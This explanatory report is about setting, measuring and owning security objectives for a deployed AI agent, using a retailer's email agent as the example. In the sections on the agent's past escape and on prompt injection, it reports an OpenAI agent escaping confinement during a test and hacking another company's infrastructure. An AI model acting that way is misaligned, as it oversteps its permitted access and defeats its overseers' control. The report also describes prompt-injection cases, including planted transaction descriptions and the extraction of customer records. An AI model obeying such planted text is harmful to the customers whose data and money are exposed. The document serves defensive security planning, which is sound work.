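# Security objectives, monitoring and reporting for deployed AI systems

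## What has to be protected in a deployed AI system, and who is responsible for it?

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and powers that go with them, from people who would steal, alter, block or abuse them. An AI system is a model plus the prompts, data, tools, software and infrastructure through which people use it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers its maker sets by training it on large amounts of data. The rest of the system is mostly ordinary software, and it contains much of what an attacker wants. An organisation that runs such a system has to decide what it is protecting and from whom. A security objective is a written statement of that decision. The organisation then takes measures to meet the objective, monitors whether they work, and reports when they fail.

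For example, a retailer might answer customer email with an agent, an AI system that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. The agent reads each message, looks up customer records, writes a reply, and can issue a refund of up to 100 euros without asking an employee. The retailer did not train the model. It pays another company for access and exchanges text with that company's model through an API (an interface by which one program calls another). The retailer's staff wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should behave, and connected the mailbox, the database and the payment system.

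ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a scenario that illustrates a common arrangement, in which a hypothetical small retailer's chatbot uses an outside provider's model to track orders and recommend products. (ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises.) Researchers have shown that this kind of system can be attacked. The security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example of its Copilot Studio product, and connected it to a test copy of a Salesforce customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the researchers got full records out of it. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own note, adds that they had found more than 3,500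 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet and that they received an $8,000 bounty for the flaw. The note lists the flaw as "fixed", but it claims only that the particular injection no longer works, not that the agents are now safe.

### The assets

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would do harm. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests an inventory of every version in use, with its datasets, software libraries and APIs, and the documents it searches for answers. The retailer's list would run roughly as follows:

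- the customer records, with names, addresses and order histories
- the money that the refund tool can pay out
- the mailbox, and with it the power to write to customers in the retailer's name
- the system prompt and the policy documents that the agent consults
- the keys and passwords with which the agent reaches the model, the database and the payment system
- the logs of past conversations, which duplicate much of the customer data
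- the model weights, which the model company holds

The connections between these items matter as much as the items themselves. A shop's public email address is worth nothing to a thief by itself, but once an agent reads the mail, anyone who can write to that address has a possible route to the records and the refunds.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and misuse

Security engineers traditionally try to protect an asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the information, and the retailer loses it when a stranger obtains a customer's address. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter the data or turn the system against its purpose. It fails if an email causes the agent to refund an order nobody placed. Availability means that rightful users can use the service when they need it. If a flood of long messages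 uses up the retailer's daily allowance of model calls by noon, customers with real complaints have to wait until the next day.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that classifies attacks by the attacker's aim. Three of the aims correspond to the traditional security objectives, but the taxonomy uses "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality", because researchers in the field use "privacy" both for secrets about the model, such as its weights, and for personal information in its training data. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth aim, misuse.

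An AI system is misused when it works as its makers built it but serves a harmful end. For example, a fraudster asks the retailer's agent for a polite message about a delayed parcel, adds a false payment link, and sends the result to a thousand strangers. No record has leaked, no data has changed and the service is still up. Vassilev and colleagues define misuse more narrowly, as deliberately getting round a technical restriction that the system's owner has placed on its use, so the fraudster's request counts only if the retailer had tried to block it. ETSI excludes misuse from the scope of its guide but expects access control, rate limits and logging to reduce it. The retailer still has to deal with misuse in either case, and it has to write down which uses it forbids because a misused agent can otherwise look the same as a busy one.

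### The main attacks

- Prompt injection is an attack in which the model takes text that it reads as instructions. In the direct form the attacker is the system's user; in the indirect form a third party plants the text in a document, web page or record that the model reads while serving someone else.
- Data poisoning is the insertion of false or malicious examples into the data from which a model learns. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, a phrase that later sets off behaviour of the attacker's choosing.
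- Extraction is the recovery of secrets by putting questions to a running system. The secret may be the model's own design and parameters, or passages of training data that the model has memorised.
- Theft of weights is the copying of the files that hold the model's learned numbers, usually through a break-in or an insider. Whoever has the weights can run the model without any of its owner's controls.
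- Compromise of a supplier is an attack on something that the system's maker gets from elsewhere, such as a trained model, a dataset or a software library. The buyer then installs the attacker's work along with the product.
- Denial of service is the overloading or disruption of a system so that its rightful users cannot use it. With a language model one short message can contribute, if it sets the model a very long task.

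These attacks require very different access. To steal the weights, an attacker has to get into the model company, which the retailer can do little to prevent. For prompt injection, an attacker only has to send an email. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

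Extraction is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The retailer should assume that outsiders will eventually read its system prompt, and keep passwords out of it. Copying the model by questions alone is much harder. The same survey cites a proof that exact extraction is impossible, but attackers can build a model that performs similarly, and researchers have used questions to recover one layer of commercial language models.

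The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn and respond, while existing cybersecurity catalogues cover ordinary break-ins. The retailer needs both lists, because an attacker with a stolen employee password can open the customer database without using the agent. Attackers can also combine weaknesses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports a security firm's finding that a series of flaws in a major retailer's assistant could let an attacker past its security controls.

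### How an AI system differs from ordinary software

A language model receives the system prompt, the email and the customer's record as a single run of text, and nothing in that text marks with certainty which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that rests on a similar confusion. A well-written database program avoids that confusion by keeping the command separate from the customer's data, so if a customer enters "delete all orders" as a surname, the program treats it only as a name.

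Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they sent two cents to a customer's account at the bank Bunq and put instructions to the model in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description too, and the planted text could turn its answer into a phishing message. The report comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the method needs no special access. The retailer's database has similar fields, such as a delivery note that a customer typed in last year. Existing defences reduce the risk of injection but do not remove it.

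Outputs also vary, because a language model usually draws each next word at random from a list of likely ones. The same email may bring a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, so one passed test proves little, and an attacker can try again. If a message works one time in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

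The model company may also replace or retrain the model behind the API, which can change the agent's behaviour even if nobody at the retailer has touched it. A malicious message that the old version ignored may work on the new one. Someone has to test the agent again after such a change, and it is not obvious which company should do it.

### Who is responsible

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, divides up the work of securing AI systems. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It covers systems that organisations intend to deploy, but not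 those that academics build only for research.

EN 304 223 has weaker legal standing than the word "requirements" suggests. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as supporting the implementation of the EU AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. But the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) connects a separate document, prEN 18282, with the requirements of EU law, but that document was still a draft in July 2026. EN 304 223 gives a retailer a good checklist, but following it does not prove compliance with the Act.

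ETSI distinguishes five roles, and one organisation can hold several.

| Role | Whom ETSI means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Those who create or adapt a model or system | The model company; also the retailer, which built the agent around the model |
| System operator | Those who put the system into their infrastructure or maintain it | The retailer |
| Data custodian | Those who control permissions for the data and its integrity | The retailer's customer-data team; the model company for its training data |
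| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | Customers who write in; support staff who take over difficult cases |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that need not interact with the system | A customer who has never written, but whose record the agent can open |

The last definition is awkward because, read literally, it describes affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. The British code uses the same phrase. The sensible reading is that the group includes people whom the system affects even though they don't use it.

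Each company is responsible for the assets that only it holds, so the model company answers for the weights and training data, and the retailer for the records, refunds and mailbox. Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to divide, because the weakness is in the model but the damage comes through the tools. ETSI requires both developers and operators to ensure that systems withstand attacks and to limit the agent's permissions on other systems to what its function needs. The 100-euro ceiling on refunds is one such limit.

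In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. Developers and operators *shall* re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so the retailer cannot rely on the model company's tests alone. It would be wise to ask in its contract for notice of changes and early access to new versions.

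### Security, safety and reliability

Security deals with adversaries and unauthorised acts. Safety is freedom from harm to people, whatever the cause, and reliability is doing the intended job consistently. An agent that misquotes the returns period is unreliable, while one that tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that produce poisonous gas when combined is unsafe, even if no attacker is involved. ETSI holds that AI security underpins all aspects of AI safety, but this is too broad, because the customer in the second example would be harmed even if every access control worked perfectly.

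A single event can involve all three. Suppose a woman moves house to escape a former partner and gives the retailer her new address. The system prompt tells the agent to ask for an order number before disclosing an address, and it nearly always does. The former partner poses as her and messages the agent repeatedly until it gives him the address without asking for the order number. The agent has skipped a step it usually performs, an outsider has obtained a confidential record, and the woman is in danger.

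An unauthorised act can also begin without a human attacker. In July 2026, Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that an OpenAI agent had escaped its confinement during a security test and hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) says companies now need to treat the agents on their systems as potential adversaries as well as targets. For the retailer, this means asking what the agent could do with its access even if nobody attacked it.

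### From objective to report

The woman's case also shows how the parts of security work fit together. The retailer might set the objective that nobody whose only access is email can obtain another customer's record. A full objective names the asset, the kind of protection, the adversary and the degree of assurance, and this one still lacks the degree of assurance. As a protective measure, the retailer has the database release a record only after the customer has logged in and confirmed the request, so the model no longer controls the release. For monitoring, the retailer logs every lookup, as ETSI requires of operators, and sets an alarm for any reply that contains an address from a record other than the confirmed customer's. It reports an alarm to the security team the same day and, if the woman's address was disclosed, also reports it to her. Without the written objective, an employee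 reading the log would have no rule for telling a breach from an ordinary lookup.

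## What does a well-defined security objective contain?

The retailer's objective that email alone should give nobody another customer's record still does not state a degree of assurance, who answers for the result, or how anyone would notice a failure. Three groups of standards writers have worked on these gaps for different readers, and an operator needs something from each. Engineers who certify products want to know whether a product resists stated threats. Managers want objectives that somebody owns and checks. European rules for the most capable AI models are meant to make developers commit to an outcome without tying them to one technique.

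### From threats to objectives to requirements

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems and payment terminals. Common Criteria (2022) defines a security objective as a "statement of an intent to counter identified threats", or to satisfy the organisation's policies and assumptions. In this scheme, a threat always consists of a threat agent performing an adverse action on an asset. For example, "a hacker copies confidential files from the company network" is a threat, but "hacking" is too vague to count because it doesn't specify what the company could lose. A specification can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation.

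The author lists the threats, the policies that the organisation has to follow and the assumptions it makes about the product's surroundings, then writes objectives in ordinary language. Every objective has to trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, which keeps out objectives that serve no purpose. Each threat, policy and assumption must also have at least one objective, which exposes gaps. The author also has to argue that achieving the objectives would deal with the threats. The author then repeats the process for the requirements, translating each objective for the product into detailed requirements from a standardised catalogue and tracing each requirement back to an objective.

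For the retailer, one such chain begins with the threat that a stranger emails the agent and obtains another customer's address. The objective is that an email alone is never enough to obtain a record, and the requirement is the database's login and confirmation step. Tracing is useful in both directions. If the retailer pays for a filter that blocks rude language but no threat on its list leads to that filter, either the filter is not a security measure or the list is missing a threat. If the list includes the threat of instructions planted in a delivery note but no requirement leads back to it, the requirements are incomplete.

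Under Common Criteria, an objective can counter a threat by eliminating it, diminishing it or limiting its effects. The retailer could eliminate refund fraud committed through the agent by removing the agent's refund tool, diminish it by requiring a login before any refund, or limit its effects by buying insurance or detecting false refunds in time to act. These options differ greatly in cost and in what the agent can still do for honest customers, so an objective worded only as "counter refund fraud" leaves much undecided.

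The scheme's distinction between a product and its environment fits AI systems less well. Evaluators test the product but accept assumptions about its environment without testing them. If evidence about a third party's component is unavailable, the author counts the component as part of the environment and adds an objective that it works as intended. The retailer's model is such a component, because another company owns it and the retailer cannot inspect it. But a prompt injection succeeds by making the model behave in unintended ways. The retailer would do better to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to work out what the database and payment system must then prevent.

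Common Criteria also takes the list of threats as given and does not cover how an author arrives at it. A note in the standard states that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the list's quality, and even a perfect tracing from an incomplete list proves little. On 14 October 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, a new source on security threats specific to AI systems that specification writers can use. According to its official scope, it is intended for organisations of any size that develop or use such systems, and it describes the consequences of the threats and ways to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026).

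An independent commentary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, counts at least a dozen threats in the new standard, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps attacks to assets and to stages in a system's life, so an author can look up the attacks that apply to a given asset. The commentary also lists gaps: the standard largely disregards insiders and accidents, leaves out AI systems that attack other AI systems, and covers attacks that worry a system's owner but not harm that people do to others with the system. A list that the retailer copied from ISO/IEC 27090 alone would therefore omit the fraudster who has the retailer's agent write phishing messages. The standard gives guidance on threats and countermeasures, but the retailer still has to decide how much protection is enough.

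### Objectives that somebody has to manage

Many organisations run their security according to ISO/IEC 27001, whose full title is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Requirements* (2022). It deals with the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation looks after its information. Under clause 6.2, security objectives have to be consistent with the organisation's security policy, be "measurable (if practicable)", and take account of applicable requirements and of the results of risk assessment and treatment. The organisation has to document the objectives, communicate them, monitor them and update them. The duty to monitor them was new in the 2022 edition. When the organisation plans how to reach an objective, it has to settle five matters:

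- what it will do
- what resources it needs
- who is responsible
- when the work will be complete
- how it will evaluate the results

An engineer's chain from threat to requirement leaves out these parts. For example, a retailer can trace its login rule fully back to a threat and still have nobody assigned to review the lookup log.

Clause 6.2 has the opposite weakness, because an objective can meet all the clause's conditions without naming an asset or an attacker. "By March, 95 per cent of employees will have completed phishing training" is measurable, has a date, and may well follow from the risk assessment. An organisation could set only objectives like this one, meet them all, and still not know whether a stranger can obtain a customer's address.

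A separate clause, 6.1.3, requires the organisation to obtain the risk owners' approval of its plan and their acceptance of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the measures are in place. This acceptance means that a particular person has agreed in advance to a particular kind of loss, and that the organisation can ask the same person again when circumstances change.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is the corresponding standard for managing AI. It defines an objective as a "result to be achieved". Its clause 6.2 sets almost the same requirements for "AI objectives" as clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 does for security objectives, and the planning questions are the same. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and European standards bodies did the same in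 March 2026.

An organisation following ISO/IEC 27001 uses the results of its risk assessment to help shape its objectives, while one following ISO/IEC 42001 uses its AI objectives to help shape its risk assessment, which then identifies risks that would help or hinder them. This order suits ISO/IEC 42001 because its objectives range well beyond security. An annex suggests eleven subjects for them, including fairness, environmental impact, maintainability and security. Its only sentence on security says that AI raises security issues beyond the classical ones. Another annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition refers organisations to ISO/IEC 27001 for a thorough treatment and recommends using the two standards together. A customer can therefore learn little from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about which attackers an organisation has prepared for.

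### Outcomes and means in the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) separates the attacker, the outcome and the technique, which security plans often treat as one. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable on the market. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its obligations, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The retailer is not one of them, but it can use the same structure.

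The Security Goal is at the top and specifies the threat actors that a developer's security is meant to stop. Under Measure 6.1, these must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects, and the developer must take account of its models' current and future capabilities. Mitigation objectives sit below the goal. Appendix 4 states them as outcomes and lists one or more measures for each. Developers who depart from a listed measure must replace it with something that achieves the same outcome.

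For example, the outcome in Appendix 4.2 is that nobody gains unauthorised access to model weights in storage or in transit. The listed measure is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys separately from the rest of the computer. A developer must protect stored weights, but it may keep its keys in another kind of secure hardware if the weights are just as safe from unauthorised access. It must justify the substitution in the Model Report that it sends to the EU's AI Office.

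The Security Goal determines whether encryption is enough. Encryption protects against a burglar who steals a disk, but it does little against an employee whose job gives her the key. Because the goal has to include insiders, the developer also needs the measures in Appendix 4 that deal with people. These include limiting how many employees can reach the weights directly, authorising each person explicitly, and checking the authorisations at least every six months.

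Separating outcome from means matters most where techniques change faster than rules. The Code's drafters proposed reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in rare and exceptional cases. Attackers change their methods more often than that. If the Code named only techniques, a developer might have to keep using one that no longer worked, or do without a better one, until the next review. Objectives set within a company can have the same problem. If someone publishes a way round the retailer's injection filter, the retailer still meets the objective "Run all email through the injection filter", but it no longer meets "Email alone releases no record" and so knows from the second objective that it has to act.

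Outcomes are harder to check than listed measures. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a disk is encrypted, but needs expertise, and probably some debate, to judge whether an unusual arrangement protects the weights equally well. For a company without that expertise, the listed measures are a sensible default.

The outcomes in Appendix 4 also give little indication of degree. Some are worded as "prevention" of an event and others as "reduction of the risk". Under a literal reading, even the smallest reduction would satisfy an outcome of the second kind, while nobody can guarantee complete prevention. Samwald and colleagues let the developer choose how strong an attacker to withstand, under a general duty to keep systemic risks acceptable. They set no minimum, though they mention a report on model weights from the American research organisation RAND as one yardstick.

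### How strong an attacker?

In that report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into an operation. They then defined five security levels based on which class of attacker a system at each level could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
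|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable such institutions |

*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes SL5 as the level for a company that is the priority target of a state's cyber effort. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says state attackers at this level may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

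A good way to state a degree of protection is to name the class of attacker the system should withstand, because a company can test this by hiring people with comparable skill, time and access and seeing how far they get. A phrase like "highly secure" is too vague to commit a company to anything. A probability of theft per year would be ideal, but companies know of too few thefts of model weights to estimate one.

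Naming the attacker also helps expose inconsistencies. Common Criteria gives the example of a specification that lists a very capable threat agent but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis. Naming the attacker also shows which risks the organisation has accepted. A company that aims for SL3 has accepted, even if only implicitly, that a determined state could probably steal its weights.

The levels describe the security that a company would probably need against a given attacker, but the company has to decide which attacker to prepare for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the scheme from weights to research ideas, which are harder to guard because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. It calls its five levels "conditional rather than prescriptive" in the same sense.

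Developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to precautions for more capable models, base that choice on what the model can do. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer that follows the Code. The August 2025 version requires the developer to have security that meets RAND's SL3 before developing a model that can solve, half of the time, hacking exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. The required level therefore rises as the model improves, and managers do not have to reconsider it under the pressure of a launch.

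This only works if the company notices that the model has improved. In METR's November 2025 revision, the hypothetical developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective computing power during training, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. METR warns that the listed precautions may be insufficient for their tier and that some tiers have no way to measure them. The template shows how a developer can use the levels, but it is not evidence that any company has reached one.

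Developers who sign the Code have a further reason to use RAND's levels. They have to explain how far their measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives the RAND report as an example. The top level still needs work, because Nevo and colleagues recommended only preliminary benchmarks for each level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a full standard for data centres that have to withstand the strongest states.

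The scale is only partly useful to the retailer because it grades the resources an attacker needs to steal well-guarded files. An amateur with an email account and some patience may succeed against a customer-service agent. The retailer should therefore describe its attackers by what they can reach, what they already know and how often they can try. The woman's former partner from the earlier example has no money or training, but he knows her name, her habits and possibly her old order numbers, and he will write to the agent a hundred times.

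### The parts of an objective

Taken together, the standards, the Code and RAND's scale yield a checklist of nine parts:

- the asset
- the property to protect: confidentiality, integrity, availability, or freedom from a stated misuse
- the threat actor, with access, knowledge and resources
- the degree: how much the actor must be unable to do, and with how much effort
- the assumptions on which the objective depends
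- a measure of success, with a threshold that calls for action
- an owner
- a review date, and the events that bring the review forward
- the residual risk, and who has accepted it

The asset, the threat actor and the assumptions come from Common Criteria, and RAND's work gives the most developed way to express the degree. The measure, the owner and the acceptance of residual risk come from ISO/IEC 27001. The Code is the best guide to the events that should trigger a review. It requires developers to update their assessment when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, and after serious incidents or near misses that involve their own model or a similar one. Reviewing only on fixed dates would be too slow for a system whose central component another company can replace overnight.

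"The assistant must be secure" contains none of the nine elements. The retailer could replace it with three objectives, one each for its records, money and service. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part | Customer records | Refunds | Replies to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Names, addresses and order histories | Money that the refund tool can pay out | The service that answers customer email |
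| Property | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| Threat actor | Anyone who can send email, including someone who knows the customer well | A fraudster with many addresses and a few real orders, but no inside access | An outsider with a script and a few hundred addresses |
| Degree | No record released by email alone, however many attempts | No more than 1,000 euros a day without an employee's approval | Replies within four working hours during a flood of up to 10,000 messages a day |
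| Assumptions | The database checks the login, whatever the model requests; the attacker lacks the customer's password | The payment system enforces both the 100-euro and the daily ceiling | The model company's service is running; the mail system can put known customers first |
| Measure and threshold | Releases without a matching login and confirmation: none. Successes in 500 scripted attempts on each new version: none | Unjustified refunds found in a weekly check of all refunds: at most 200 euros | Customers with open orders who get an answer in time: at least 95 per cent each week |
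| Owner | Head of customer data | Head of finance | Head of customer service |
| Review | Every six months; on any new tool, data field or model version; after a near miss | Every three months; on any change to a ceiling; after a week above the threshold | Every September, before the Christmas season; on any change in the allowance of model calls |
| Accepted residual risk | Someone with a stolen password can read that customer's record | Up to 7,000 euros lost between two weekly checks | A larger flood, or a failure at the model company, delays replies until the next day |

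The head of each department has to accept the last entry in writing. The 7,000-euro figure follows from the other entries, since a fraudster can take at most 1,000 euros a day for seven days before the weekly check. If the head of finance finds that too much, she can lower the daily ceiling or have someone check every day, and she can estimate the cost of either change.

The degree has the largest effect on the design. The retailer tolerates no release of records by email, so it gives the model no control over their release. It tolerates a limited loss on refunds, so the agent can keep the refund tool under a ceiling. If the retailer tolerated no false refunds, an employee would have to approve every refund, and there would be little point in having the agent handle them.

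Changing the threat actor can make a good measure irrelevant. If the retailer added its own support staff to the column on records, the login rule would no longer help, because employees open records with their own accounts. The retailer would need to log staff lookups and have somebody review them. The description of the asset also affects which measures are needed. "Names, addresses and order histories" covers copies of that information too, so the conversation logs need the same protection as the database. A retailer that had written "the customer database" might have left the logs in a folder that the whole company can read.

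The property determines which kind of measure is relevant. A ceiling protects the integrity of the refunds but doesn't keep the recipients secret. The retailer can use the assumptions to decide what else to test. Everything in the refunds column assumes that the payment system itself enforces the ceilings. If the only ceiling is a sentence in the system prompt, a manipulated model can exceed it, and only the bank balance limits how much it can refund in a day.

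The remaining parts of the objective determine what happens later. If the check finds 300 euros of unjustified refunds, nobody has to debate whether this is serious, because the threshold is already set, and the head of finance has to lower the ceiling or find the cause. The owner needs the authority to switch off a tool, even on a Saturday evening. The review trigger determines whether the retailer starts using the model company's new version on the day it appears or waits for the 500 scripted attempts. The retailer can use the accepted residual risk to decide whether to buy insurance or offer a second login step for customers who ask for one.

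The retailer does not need an objective for every asset, and it is better off with three that staff use than twelve that they file away. At nine parts each, objectives for a dozen assets would make more than a hundred entries, which a small company may find excessive and most of which nobody would read. Each objective must address a threat, which already rules out some assets, and several assets can share an objective. For instance, the keys and passwords matter mainly because they give access to the records and the money, so the objectives for those can cover them too.

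### Objectives that resist measurement

Some of the most important objectives are the hardest to measure. For example, a threshold of no successes in 500 attempts is less strict than it looks. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of no successes in 500 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.6 per cent. An agent that gives way once in about 170 attempts would therefore still pass the test one time in twenty. The calculation also ignores the fact that real attackers learn from their failures.

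So the test alone cannot support the claim that no record leaves by email, and the support has to come from the design. If the database refuses any request that lacks a customer's login, it does not matter how often the model gives in to an attempt, and an engineer can confirm that the database does this by reading a fairly short piece of code. Common Criteria calls for this kind of reasoning by requiring a justification for every link between a threat and an objective. The scripted attempts are still useful because they may reveal that the code does not do what the engineer believed.

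The problem is worse for stolen weights, because a competent intelligence service would try to copy the files without leaving a trace. A count of zero known thefts may mean that a company has excellent security or that it has no means of noticing a theft. The words "if practicable" in ISO/IEC 27001 leave room for objectives that can't be measured directly. A developer can still measure things that ought to make theft harder, such as the share of devices holding weights that are listed in its register. It can also have outsiders test its security. Appendix 4.5 of the Code calls for independent security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. The objective should state that none of these methods measures theft itself.

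Such substitutes are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people treat it as a target. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the retailer's head of customer service is at 93 per cent in a busy week and needs 95. He could have the agent answer every message at once with a note that a colleague will be in touch, so that every customer gets an answer within four hours without getting any help. Or he might notice that the login step holds up many requests for order details, and ask the engineers to drop it for "simple" questions. That would improve his figure but remove the protection of the records. The refund figure has the same weakness, since the easiest way to find fewer unjustified refunds is to check refunds less carefully.

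If numerical security targets are doing harm, it is better to make the figures harder to distort than to drop them. A department without a security figure still has figures for sales, costs and reply times. Its staff will work towards those, and an objective that nobody measures tends to be neglected. The retailer can pair measures that fail in opposite ways, such as the time to answer and the share of customers who have to write again. For refunds, finance can add a few invented false claims to each weekly check and record how many the checkers find. A low count of unjustified refunds is good evidence only if the checkers caught the invented ones.

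It also helps if the person who reports the figure has no stake in it. Under the Code, a developer can meet the requirements on responsibility by assigning the monitoring of risk management to an executive who is not also in charge of research or products. A retailer with thirty employees cannot create such a post, but it can have finance count the late replies and customer service check the refunds.

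Finally, the retailer should keep the objective fixed but be willing to replace the threshold. The objective is that customers get help during a flood, and the 95 per cent figure is only a way to tell whether they do. If staff have learned to meet that figure without helping anyone, the owner can change the measure the same week.

These remedies work best where the retailer can count the harm directly, as with money, or can take the decision away from the model, as with records. The agent has to judge whether a complaint deserves a refund by reading what the customer wrote, and any target for how often it may judge wrongly depends on how easily an outsider can manipulate the model.

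## Which objectives can be met when a model can be manipulated through its input?

The retailer's agent decides on small refunds by reading what customers write, so anyone who can write to it can try to steer the decision. "No prompt injection" would be a poor addition to the retailer's objectives for records, refunds and replies, because nobody yet knows how to meet it. It also specifies a technique and leaves out the loss, so an email that makes the agent reply in rhyme would breach it just as one that makes the agent disclose an address would. And the retailer could meet this objective and still put the woman in danger, because her former partner might get her address without planting any instructions, just by being plausible and persistent.

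### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), because programmers found a reliable fix for SQL injection and the comparison could suggest that a fix for prompt injection is only a matter of time.

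Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the customer's text. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including the stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give priority to the system prompt, or put tags around the email to mark it as data. These measures make the model less likely to obey instructions in the email, but it still can. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

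David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick work less often and do less damage. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model. David C also warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword a message endlessly, and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

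The argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with a firm boundary. But leading developers don't claim to have built one. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026). By March 2026, OpenAI was comparing the attacks to social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates an employee (Lang, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). Companies limit what a deceived employee can do because they don't expect to prevent every deception.

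Anthropic takes a similar view in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a report on how it tested the model. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

Developers have made attacks less likely to succeed. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The company reports a sixfold reduction in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct injection. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content, which is how a planted delivery note would reach the retailer's agent.

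### Limits on what a manipulated model can do

An organisation can still meet an objective that limits the consequences of manipulation if something other than the model enforces the limit. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which don't rely on a language model and always treat the same request the same way. To find out where it needs them, the retailer can assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, then ask what the attacker could do with the customer database, the mailbox and the refund tool.

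A system has least privilege if it can do only what its task requires. The agent needs only one order at a time, so the database should not let it list all customers. It needs to answer only people who have written in, so the mail system should block messages to anyone else. That limit would also hamper a fraudster who wants the agent to send phishing messages to a thousand strangers.

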